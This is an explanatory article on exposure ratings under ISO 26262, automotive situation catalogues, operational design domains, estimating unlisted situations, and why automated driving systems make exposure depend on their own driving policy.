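# Exposure ratings and operational design domains: can the situations of general-purpose AI be catalogued?

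## How do car engineers rate exposure to a driving situation?

In ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, exposure is a rating of how often, or for how long, a vehicle is in a driving situation where a particular fault could hurt someone. For example, a headlight failure is harmless at noon but can kill someone on an unlit country road at night. The rating helps determine how much effort engineers must put into preventing the fault. In practice, engineers rate exposure using a shared catalogue that assigns a class to each driving situation. They also need the vehicle function to be narrow enough that they can state beforehand what it does and where it operates.

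General-purpose AI has neither. A language model that developers build into many products is used in situations that nobody has listed. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, can also choose or create the situations it acts in. Whether anything like an exposure rating could work for such systems depends first on what the rating requires in cars.

### From malfunction to safety goal

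ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The first edition dates from 2011 and the second, now in force, from December 2018. The rating procedure is in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). After a periodic review, ISO decided to revise this part and now lists it as "to be revised", a stage that started on 8 July 2024 and was completed on 19 April 2025. The 2018 text applies until a third edition replaces it.

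The standard covers only malfunctions. A camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

Engineers call the procedure a hazard analysis and risk assessment. It begins with an "item", which Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, describes as the system or systems that implement one function at the level of the whole vehicle. Steering and the driving lights are both items. Each item gets its own analysis, and according to the consultancy Kugler Maag, the car manufacturer is responsible for it, not the supplier. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020) explain in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* that the analysts consider the item without its internal safety mechanisms. The analysis is supposed to determine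 how strong that protection must be, so it should not assume the protection is already there.

The analysts then work out how the item can malfunction. One common method applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" or "incorrect direction", to each function in turn. The analysts trace every malfunction to a hazard of the whole vehicle. A car drifting out of its lane is a hazard in this sense, while a broken sensor wire is not yet one. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) notes that ISO 26262 requires vehicle-level hazards so that engineers can evaluate the consequences of each. The analysis counts only injury to people, not damage to the car or to the maker's reputation.

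The consequences of a hazard depend on where the car is and what it is doing. So the analysts pair each hazard with operational situations, the scenarios that can occur during a vehicle's life, such as driving on a wet motorway. They then rate these pairs, which are called hazardous events. Kugler Maag's example is lights that go out while the car is on a winding country road in the dark. The situations have to include foreseeable misuse by drivers, such as following the car in front too closely.

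Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity, from S0 to S3, grades the injury that could follow, from none to injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. Controllability, from C0 to C3, grades how well the people involved could avoid that injury by reacting in time. This usually means an average driver, but it can also mean a pedestrian who jumps clear. C3 applies where people would avert the harm in fewer than 90 per cent of cases. Exposure, from E0 to E4, grades the driving situation.

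The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The levels run from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. An event that falls below A is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. The engineers derive a safety goal from each event with an ASIL. This goal is a top-level requirement, such as preventing unintended acceleration, and it takes the event's level. If the engineers merge several similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest of their levels. Every technical requirement further down inherits its level in the same way.

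### Exposure and its two scales

ISO 26262 defines exposure as the state of being in an operational situation that "can be hazardous if coincident ...". For a headlight failure, the exposure rating covers only how likely the car is to be somewhere dark when the headlights fail. How often they fail is a matter of reliability and does not affect the rating. ISO 21448 uses the term slightly differently. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), that standard describes exposure as the probability of encountering "triggering conditions", the circumstances that bring out a weakness in a system that has not failed.

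Exposure should therefore not depend on how engineers build the item. Schranner and colleagues apply this to a manufacturer that sells one drivetrain in many variants. The manufacturer has to reassess severity and controllability for each variant, since a stronger engine makes an unwanted acceleration worse, but the exposure class stays the same because the roads and the weather are the same. The whole scheme relies on this assumption, which is sound for a conventional car.

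Part 3 describes the classes in words and, in an annex that offers guidance and sets no requirements, attaches figures on two scales.

| Class | Probability | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | none given | none given |
| E1 | Very low | none given | less than once a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E2 | Low | under 1% | a few times a year for the great majority of drivers |
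| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% | once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High | over 10% | on almost every drive |

Kugler Maag mentions 400 hours a year as a usual assumption for a passenger car. On that basis, a situation that takes up less than four hours a year is E2, and one that takes up more than forty is E4.

Which scale applies depends on how the fault causes harm. Duration is the right measure for faults that are dangerous only at the moment they occur. If a car's lights fail, for example, the danger depends on whether it is dark at that moment, and the chance of that equals the share of driving time the car spends in darkness. If faults occur at a rate λ and the car spends a share p of its operating time in the dangerous situation, then faults occur in that situation at the rate λp.

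Other faults cause no harm until a particular situation arises. An airbag that has silently failed makes no difference to an ordinary drive, and the driver may not learn of it for years, but it causes harm at the next collision. For such faults, exposure depends on how often the situation arises. Its share of operating time is not a useful measure, because a collision lasts only a fraction of a second but the fault will still be there whenever it happens. If the fault stays hidden for a time T and the situation arises f times per unit of time, the car will meet the situation about fT times with the fault present.

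The choice of scale can change the rating considerably. If a driver reverses for ten seconds on every half-hour trip, reversing is rated E2 by duration, because it takes up about 0.6 per cent of operating time, but E4 by frequency, because it happens on almost every drive. An exposure rating therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the analyst used. Both measures are also used outside ISO 26262. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a proposal for evaluating automated vehicles, lets exposure be either a rate, such as once per hour, or a proportion of driving time, such as 1 per cent.

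### How the three ratings combine

The standard presents the ASIL as a lookup table, but it can also be found by adding the three class numbers, as Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10, the maximum, gives D. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, as does a zero in any of the three ratings.

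When a hazardous event has the worst severity and controllability ratings, S3 and C3, those ratings contribute 6 to its total, and exposure determines the ASIL. The event is ASIL A at E1, B at E2, C at E3 and D at E4. Exposure alone moves this event from the lowest ASIL to the highest, even though the injury is equally severe and equally hard to avoid in all four cases.

Adding class numbers is a convention that engineers have agreed on, and it has some basis in arithmetic. The limits on the duration scale lie a factor of ten apart, so one class up means roughly ten times the exposure, and adding such steps works like multiplying probabilities. Severity fits this reading less well, since no one can say that a fatal injury is ten times as bad as a severe one.

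The rule also produces few top-level ratings. Excluding zero ratings, there are 36 combinations. One gives ASIL D, three give C, six give B, eight give A and the remaining 18 give QM.

The level affects the permissible rate of random hardware failures, which engineers count in "fit", where one fit is one failure in a billion hours. Schildbach cites limits of 10 fit at ASIL D and 100 fit at ASIL C or B. Lowering the exposure rating of an S3 and C3 event from E4 to E3 thus allows ten times as many dangerous hardware failures. It also makes development cheaper, and Schranner and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies this as a standing incentive to rate exposure low. The standard counters this incentive by requiring the analyst to choose the higher class where there is reasonable doubt. It also requires an independent review of the analysis.

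Exposure can lower a rating so far that a potentially fatal event ends up as QM. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) gives an example in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison of standards for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but in a tight curve on a motorway exit the forward radar may fail to slow the car enough, and it could run into the vehicle in front. The severity is S3. The standard's own example tables put exiting a highway at E2 and the loss of a driver assistance system at C0 or C1, so the sum is at most 6, which gives QM. Van Eikema Hommes acknowledges that other situations may well produce a higher level for the same hazard, and that the highest level counts. The objection is that where no valid statistics exist,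 the standard lets experts estimate exposure, and psychologists have found people to be poor judges of rare events. The cautious value for an unmeasured exposure would be 100 per cent.

### A worked example: a car that steers too much

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) is a full, publicly available assessment from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. It follows the ISO 26262 procedure for a generic system that continuously steers a car towards the middle of its lane.

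They list 24 functions of the system, from detecting lane markings to requesting torque from the steering. They apply seven guidewords to these functions and find 153 malfunctions, of which 113 can lead to a hazard. For example, if the system calculates too high a value for how hard it must steer to return to its path, the car swerves. The vehicle-level hazard is an excessive sideways adjustment that takes the car out of its lane or off the road.

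Four variables define the operational situations: vehicle speed in four bands, six types of road, whether the driver is carrying out a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and whether pedestrians are present. These give 96 combinations. Many make no sense, such as driving at over 130 km/h on a local street, and the final list has 48 situations. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) gives the ratings for each situation. The rows below concern the swerve in a car at the lowest level of automation, where the driver remains in charge.

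| Situation | Probable crash | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 130 km/h, undivided main highway, driver manoeuvring | Head-on collision | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| 100 to 130 km/h, undivided main highway, no manoeuvre | Head-on collision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| 100 to 130 km/h, divided main highway, no manoeuvre | Impact with a rigid obstacle beside the road | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
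| Under 40 km/h, local road with pedestrians, no manoeuvre | Collision with a pedestrian | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |

In the first three rows, severity and controllability stay at their maximum, and the level rises from B to D because of exposure alone. None of the situations for this hazard is rated E1, the lowest step. In the last row, exposure is at its maximum, but the level falls back to B because the driver can easily correct the swerve at low speed.

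Becker and colleagues rate fast driving on a divided highway E4 because it makes up over 10 per cent of operating time, in line with the limit in the standard's annex. The hazard as a whole receives ASIL D because its worst situation determines the rating. Engineers must therefore apply ASIL D rigour to the safety goal of preventing excessive sideways adjustments that take the car out of its lane. For the opposite hazard in the same car, a system that steers too little, the analysts assume the same frequent situations but assign ASIL B because they judge that an attentive driver can simply steer.

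However, the exposure ratings are not entirely consistent. Driving slowly on an interstate without any manoeuvre is rated E4 in the table for too little steering and E2 in the table for too much. Exposure is a property of the situation, so the rating should be the same in both. A neighbouring entry gives a collision with a pedestrian the mildest injury class, so a block of values seems to have slipped by one row. The slip does not affect the result, because only the worst row counts. But it shows how much manual work such tables require, and why an industry might prefer to settle the exposure classes once.

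### The German catalogue of situations

The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) publishes agreed exposure ratings in VDA 702, *Situation catalog E-Parameter as per ISO 26262-3:2018*. The second version dates from June 2023. VDA (2023) intends the catalog as an industry-wide database for hazard analyses. Each entry describes a situation, gives its exposure class by duration and by frequency where each is relevant, and refers to any specific data behind the class.

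Experts assign the exposure classes after evaluating various sources of data. They focus on ordinary cars and exclude motor homes and taxis. The exclusion is sensible because a taxi spends far more hours in city traffic and at night than a family car of the same model, so its exposure to both is different. Exposure also differs between countries. A class for driving on snow that suits Bavaria would not suit Sicily, and Kugler Maag lists the target region among the factors that may affect the outcome of an analysis.

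Schranner and colleagues used entry FS020 from the earlier version of the catalogue, "Driving on road with low friction", which has class E3. Low friction here means a friction coefficient below about 0.5. They take this entry as the setting for a drivetrain fault that suddenly delivers full engine torque while the car makes a right-angled turn in a city at about 12 km/h. They also consider the same fault on a straight road with normal grip, a situation the catalogue rates E4. They look up the exposure class in the catalogue, then calculate which variant of the vehicle would be the most dangerous in each setting.

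The entry covers low friction but not turning. Turning on a slippery road is rarer than driving on one, so a narrower entry might deserve a lower exposure class. Specialists disagree about how finely to divide situations. VDA does not claim that its catalogue is complete, and the catalogue is not binding and does not change the requirements of ISO 26262. The manufacturer, not VDA, remains responsible for judging the circumstances of its own vehicle. Still, with a shared list, each company does not have to argue over how often it rains, and reviewers can more easily spot a suspiciously low class.

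### The operational design domain

A catalogue of this kind describes how people drive, but not where a particular function may operate. Most conventional items don't need that specified, because brakes, for example, have to work wherever the car can go. Developers of automated driving systems do have to specify where and in what conditions a system may operate, because one that steers and brakes by itself may be fit for motorways in daylight but unfit for a village street in snow.

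The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. The term comes from SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. The conditions can include the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day, the speed and the surrounding traffic. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the ODD belongs in the description of the item, at the very start of the hazard analysis, and must identify the road types and the parts of the map where the function may be active. The magazine expands the abbreviation as "operational domain definition".

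Drawing this boundary makes the rest of the analysis manageable. Schildbach warns that the requirements for an automated vehicle grow with the variety of roads, weather, animals and other drivers, and that they may grow without limit. Schildbach sees restricting the vehicle to specific, well-defined environments as part of the solution.

An ODD and a situation catalogue both describe roads and weather, but the ODD sets which situations the function has to handle, and the catalogue rates how common each situation is. Heavy rain, for example, is either inside or outside the ODD, while the catalogue gives it a class according to how much of it drivers meet. Without the catalogue, engineers would not know which situations inside the ODD deserve the most attention.

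The boundary can also alter the weights. Suppose a driver spends a quarter of all driving time on motorways, and 3 per cent of all driving time in motorway roadworks. For a function that works everywhere, roadworks are E3. A function that works only on motorways can be active for a quarter of the time, and roadworks take up 12 per cent of that quarter, which is E4. With S3 and C3, the smaller denominator raises the required level from C to D, although the driver and the roads are the same.

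## When can a catalogue of situations be trusted?

In the roadworks example, the exposure class rises from E3 to E4 even though nobody drives differently. The class depends on assumptions as well as on traffic, and we can derive the assumptions a catalogue has to make from the arithmetic behind the rating.

A fault with rate λ occurs in a given situation at the rate λp, where p is the situation's share of operating time. Let h be the chance that the fault seriously injures someone there. Over situations 1, 2, 3 and so on, the fault then causes serious injuries at the rate

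λ(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …).

A catalogue supplies the values of p. It has to cover what can happen, because omitting a situation removes a term and makes the total too low. Its users have to agree how finely to divide the situations, because they convert each p into a class separately. The values have to be measurable and remain stable while the cars are on the road. They also must not depend on the system being rated. This holds for conventional cars because the driver decides where and how to drive.

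### Coverage and stability on ordinary roads

No list contains everything that can happen on a road. For ordinary cars, a hazard takes the ASIL of its worst situation, so an omission matters only if the missing situation would have received a higher level than every situation on the list. The swerving car that Becker and colleagues assessed already reaches ASIL D, the highest level, on a divided highway, so no forgotten situation could raise its level. Omissions are a risk for hazards that have a low level because all their listed situations are mild or rare.

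Drivers also cope with many situations that nobody has listed. If a mattress is lying in the road, the driver has to recognise it, and a conventional brake only has to work when the driver presses the pedal.

The frequency of driving situations is also usually stable enough for a catalogue, because roads, climates and commuting habits change slowly and the exposure classes are wide. A situation that takes up 3 per cent of driving time would have to more than triple to reach E4. One that takes up 9 per cent could reach E4 after a modest increase, so a catalogue still needs revision from time to time.

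### How finely should analysts cut the entries?

Suppose a steering fault is dangerous on wet motorways and has the worst severity and controllability ratings, S3 and C3. In this example, which uses invented numbers, cars spend 12 per cent of their driving time on wet motorways. An analyst divides this situation into three speed bands and five levels of traffic density. If the fifteen parts are equally common, each takes up 0.8 per cent of driving time.

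| Entry | Share of driving time | Exposure | Sum of S, E and C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet motorway, undivided | 12% | E4 | 10 | D |
| Each of the fifteen parts | 0.8% | E2 | 8 | B |

All fifteen hazardous events are now rated ASIL B, and so is the safety goal, but the car still spends 12 per cent of its time on wet motorways. At the hardware failure limits Schildbach cites, the permitted number of dangerous failures there therefore rises from 1.2 to 12 per billion hours.

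Part 3 of ISO 26262 requires analysts to ensure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not inappropriately lower the ASIL, and it suggests combining similar situations. The rule to choose the higher class in case of doubt doesn't help when a situation is split into parts that are each clearly E2. Analysts can still divide a situation to judge severity or controllability more precisely, but they should add up the shares of all the parts in which the fault leads to the same harm before they look up the exposure class. The standing incentive to rate exposure low discourages them from doing so.

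There are also good reasons for detail. The tables in the standard's annex give exposure classes for single situations, and Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014), in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*, warn that using them can make exposure ratings too high or too low. A crash usually requires several circumstances at once, so they propose rating the combination. Suppose a fault is dangerous only on wet bends, and cars spend 20 per cent of their time on bends and 15 per cent on wet roads. Each circumstance alone is E4. If they are independent, they coincide 3 per cent of the time, which is E3. If they tend to occur together, as in a wet mountain region, the share is higher.

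Both corrections follow from probability theory. A situation becomes rarer when several circumstances must coincide, and the shares of alternative circumstances add up when any one of them is enough for the crash. An analyst who multiplies for the coincidences but forgets to add the alternatives repeats the splitting error.

### Do experts agree on exposure?

Some frequencies are easy to measure, since weather services record rain and instrumented cars record speed. But many ratings rest on judgement. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested how far that judgement varies.

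They brought together twelve practitioners from Europe and North America, eight of whom had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants worked in three groups of four for four 25-minute rounds. In every round, each group had to agree on ratings for the same two hazardous events. The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event it drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unintentionally. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, including a table of collision speeds.

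| Round | Rules | ASIL for driving into a person | ASIL for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | no | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | yes | three different levels, up to two apart | three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | yes | up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

The organisers gave no rules for exposure because they and a separate set of experts expected everyone to choose E4, but the groups did not. For the collision with a person, exposure varied more than severity or controllability. For unintended braking, it also varied widely in the first two rounds, then became the most consistent of the three ratings. The disagreement was between groups, as no group changed its exposure rating between the second and third rounds, when its membership stayed the same.

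This experiment was small, and ISO 26262 was not written for vehicles like the pod. The participants also knew less about the pod than a real project team would. One group said that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and that they needed to know the product's intended environment. Some of the spread in ratings may therefore come from different ideas of where the pod would drive. A catalogue and an operational design domain could reduce such disagreement, though the workshop tested neither. But ratings can agree and still be wrong. Khastgir and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a prescribed method makes results converge without guaranteeing their accuracy, and the same applies to an industry that looks up its classes in one list.

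Another cause of inconsistency is the wording of the situations. In *SAHARA*, a doctoral thesis on structured hazard analysis, Kemmann (2015) objects that analysts describe situations in free text, whose ambiguity makes it hard to estimate likelihoods consistently. Kemmann replaces the text with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the factors that make up a situation, with main branches for the vehicle, the environment and the interaction between them. A second technique compares a new situation with ones that analysts have already rated, to help them choose an exposure class.

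With this structure, software can detect that driving on a wet motorway at night is a special case of driving on a wet motorway. The special case cannot be more common than the general one, so a higher exposure class for it must be a mistake. The same comparison could catch an analysis that rates one situation E4 in one table and E2 in another, as the lane-centring assessment does. Kemmann reports that the method produces more consistent assessments and lets engineers reuse rated situations efficiently. A person or a dataset must still supply the frequencies.

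### Triggering conditions and unknown situations

The hazards discussed so far begin with a fault, but those in ISO 21448 begin with a triggering condition. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

Strictly, the probability of meeting such a condition is separate from exposure. ISO 21448 calls this probability "occurrence" and shows it in diagrams as a fourth factor in risk, beside severity, exposure and controllability, but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 formally defines it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* proposes using ISO 21448's passing description as the definition. Exposure then covers the rest of the situation, such as whether another car is following closely when the brakes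 come on.

Suppose a misleading sign makes the system brake once every 1,000 hours, and another car follows closely 20 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, dangerous braking occurs once every 5,000 hours. But if such signs stand mainly on busy roads, where another car follows closely 60 per cent of the time, it occurs about once every 1,700 hours. A catalogue that lists only the two separate frequencies does not show which case applies. A condition can also cause an error that is corrected before it leads to harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera that loses the car in front for one frame because of glare, an error that the software tracking objects over time will very likely correct.

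ISO 21448 also differs from a conventional catalogue by accounting for the gaps in the list. Under its definitions, a weakness in the specification or in performance may be "known or unknown" at a given time. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and another for monitoring vehicles after release.

This matters more for automated driving because the system must perceive and interpret its surroundings itself. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on finding critical scenarios. They call the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite" and know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely. It can therefore be unclear whether a car failed inside its domain or left it.

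Even a modest number of features produces a long catalogue. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), a framework for measuring the coverage of test drives, notes that n independent yes-or-no features generate 2ⁿ classes of scenario, so twenty features give over a million. A tree of dependent features can remove impossible combinations, such as overtaking where there is only one lane, but it cannot include a feature that nobody has thought of. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls ignorance of whether something relevant exists "ontological uncertainty" and argues that it can never be disregarded for autonomous systems in an open environment.

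### How much has the list missed?

Statisticians can estimate how often unknown situations will occur, even though nobody can list them. The best-known method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The method estimates the share of occurrences that belong to unseen types as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types observed exactly once.

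Suppose engineers record 1,000 driving scenes at random and sort them into types, and 40 of the types occur only once. They can then estimate that about 4 per cent (40/1,000) of driving happens in types of scene that the recordings do not contain. If they removed one of the 1,000 scenes at random, the chance that its type would be absent from the remaining 999 is 40 in 1,000, because this is true only of the types that occur once. The next scene they record has almost the same chance of being a type absent from the 1,000, because it is also a random scene compared with nearly the same number of others.

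The result is a share of driving. It does not measure how many types are missing or how dangerous they are. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at worst about 0.61/n, where n is the number of scenes. For 1,000 scenes, that is a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 4 per cent. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.1 points would take about 610,000 scenes. Those scenes would have to be independent, but successive seconds of one trip are nearly identical. Near-duplicates reduce the number of types that occur only once, which makes the recordings look more complete than they are.

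The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the scenes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing approach to situations that a dataset contains fewer than a chosen number of times. They applied it to motion-sensor recordings of two people, cut into 1,533 windows of five seconds. Sorting the windows by activity alone gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of activity in poorly covered states rose with each refinement, although the recordings were the same.

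With a still finer division, about 95 per cent fell into states with fewer than five observations. Pal and colleagues found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the match as evidence that the method works across fields. It could equally result from cutting two small datasets very finely. Their windows also overlap by half, so the observations are not independent. The experiment does show that a claim such as "the list covers 96 per cent of driving" is meaningless unless it gives the size of the categories. Splitting therefore distorts a catalogue by lowering the exposure class of each entry and raising the share of situations that seem to be missing.

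Studies of driving data have used related methods. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) fits a curve to the growth in coverage as researchers add recordings. It describes each scenario by two numbers, the speeds at which a road user enters and leaves, and extracts 13,599 such pairs from inD, a public traffic dataset. From the curve, it estimates that the pairs cover 81.52 per cent of real-world combinations. By this estimate, the data lack almost a fifth of the combinations, even though the description is very simple and leaves out weather, visibility and most of what the road users do.

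Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, accept that testers can always find a new type of scenario. They treat how much data testers need as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. The chance of missing a category that makes up 0.1 per cent of scenarios falls below 5 per cent after about 3,000 independent recordings. If there are 1,000 such categories, testers need about 9,900 recordings to be 95 per cent sure of seeing them all. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) reverses the calculation, starting with the size of a dataset and finding the frequency above which it very probably contains every category. The dataset can then be called complete for categories above that frequency,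 but it may still lack rarer ones.

The rare categories may together matter a great deal. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that unusual driving situations are likely to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many rare types add up to a substantial share. If five hundred types each take up 0.01 per cent of driving time, together they take up 5 per cent. By duration, each type is rated E2 at most, but together they are E3. The effect on the ratings is the same as if an analyst had split one situation into many.

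Engineers can continue the count after they have finished the list. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a blog post on measuring the safety of self-driving cars, recommends tracking the rate of "surprises", which are events that reveal a gap in the requirements or in the description of the operational design domain. Ordinary software bugs do not count, and not every takeover by a safety driver does. If surprises come every hour in testing, they will probably come every hour after release. A falling rate suggests that the list is getting closer to complete, provided people are really looking for surprises. A rising rate can mean that the system has become worse at handling the unexpected, or that the world has changed and the stability condition no longer holds.

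### A probability distribution in place of a list

A more ambitious remedy is to model the whole design domain as a probability distribution. Wiesbrock (2026) motivates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with the example of an image classifier that correctly recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, it is 90.7 per cent. A test therefore needs to include situations in the right proportions as well as cover the full set.

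Wiesbrock proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology", which divides the domain into cells and assigns each cell a probability. Entering a probability for every combination of features by hand would be unmanageable, so engineers specify how common each feature is and how features depend on one another, for instance that temperatures are higher in summer. An algorithm then works out the joint probabilities. Engineers can draw representative test cases from the model and calculate how many tests they need for a given level of confidence.

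Using such a model to rate exposure would remove the splitting problem. Engineers could add up the probabilities of all the cells in which a fault is dangerous and assign a class to the total, which stays the same however finely they divide the cells. The dependencies would also account for cases like the road signs that stand mainly on busy roads. Wiesbrock's worked example is automatic train operation, with models of the track, signals, weather, road crossings and people nearby. This is a favourable case because a train cannot leave its track.

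The probabilities still need a source, and Wiesbrock suggests comparing the model with recorded statistics. Engineers can assign probabilities only to what the ontology names, so they would also need to estimate the probability of everything else, for example from the share of newly recorded scenes that fit none of the cells.

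## What happens to exposure when the car makes the driving decisions?

An automated driving system (ADS) violates the condition that exposure must not depend on the system being rated, because it decides where the car goes and how fast. RISE's *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), a summary of a Swedish research project on how to show that automated vehicles are safe, points out that driving safely is part of an ADS's function because the system performs the whole driving task for sustained periods.

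*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the same project, gives four reasons why the ISO 26262 analysis does not suit such a system. One is that nobody can show that the list of situations is complete unless the operational design domain is very narrow.

A hazard analysis also fixes one frequency for each situation across the whole domain and the car's whole life. But snow is common in January and absent in July, and the number of pedestrians running across a street varies with the place and the hour. Assigning a single exposure class to either can make the design too cautious most of the time. An automated driving system could instead use current data about its surroundings.

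The remaining two reasons concern the system's own choices. The situations an ADS meets depend on its earlier decisions, so exposure is partly a result of the design. This also means engineers cannot tell whether a fault is a hazard without knowing how the car will drive with it.

### The braking example

Warg and colleagues illustrate both points with a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. If a person is driving, this is clearly a hazard, because the driver expects stronger braking and may approach a pedestrian too fast. The analysts then have to determine how often a driver needs to brake much harder than 4 m/s² to avoid an accident, and they can use statistics on ordinary driving to do so.

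An ADS that knows about the braking fault can compensate by driving more slowly. Ignoring reaction time, a car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With 50 metres of clear road ahead, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from about 100 km/h. If the fault limits braking to 4 m/s², the car can still stop within the 50 metres by slowing to 72 km/h. Whether a given braking capacity is critical therefore depends on the car's speed and the clear road ahead.

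Suppose the developers set the system to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable. The car will keep longer gaps and slow down earlier, and it will very rarely need much more than 4 m/s². If human drivers need such hard braking a few times a year, the exposure class is E2, but it drops to E1 if the ADS needs it less than once a year. With the worst severity and controllability ratings, a setting that the developers chose for comfort then lowers the level for the braking fault from ASIL B to ASIL A.

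Warg and colleagues warn that the safety proof can become circular if engineers give the brakes a lower level because the car drives gently, since whether it will always drive gently is part of what they have to prove. If nobody has made the comfort setting a safety requirement, a later software update could make the car drive more briskly. It would then need to brake hard more often, with brakes developed for the lower level.

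Engineers can break the circle by making gentle driving a safety requirement with its own integrity level, but they would have to do the same for every choice that affects an exposure rating. A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and exposure is policy-dependent when it depends on this rule as well as on the surroundings. Much of an ADS's exposure is policy-dependent.

### Limits on outcomes: the quantitative risk norm

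Warg and colleagues propose removing situations from the top-level safety requirements and limiting outcomes instead. Their quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm, whatever situation leads to it.

The engineers first define consequence classes. The paper's example has three for injuries of increasing severity and three for lesser events, such as damaged bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. Each class has a strict frequency limit. The engineers then sort all possible incidents into types that are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type. For each consequence class j, the following must hold:

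f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

Here f(j,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the limit for that consequence class. If incidents of type k occur at rate f(k), and a share s(j,k) of them leads to consequence j, then f(j,k) = f(k) × s(j,k).

The table shows a small allocation with invented numbers, all per billion operating hours. The split for slow collisions, 70 per cent light injuries and 30 per cent moderate ones, follows an illustration in the paper.

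| Incident type | Allowed incidents | Light injury | Moderate or severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| The same at 10 to 70 km/h | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Every other incident with an injury | 50 | 30 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | | 760 | 378 | 12 |
| Limit | | 1,000 | 400 | 10 |

The allocation fails because it allows 12 deaths and the limit is 10. Preventing more of the slow collisions would not help, since they contribute no deaths. If the engineers reduce the allowance for the faster collisions from 100 to 70, the totals become 751, 360 and 9, and all three are within their limits. Each incident type then gets one safety goal, which for the faster collisions is to keep them below 70 per billion hours.

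The types have to be useful to designers. Warg and colleagues see no point in separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h, but a boundary at 10 km/h may make sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be useless because the car's sensors cannot recognise them.

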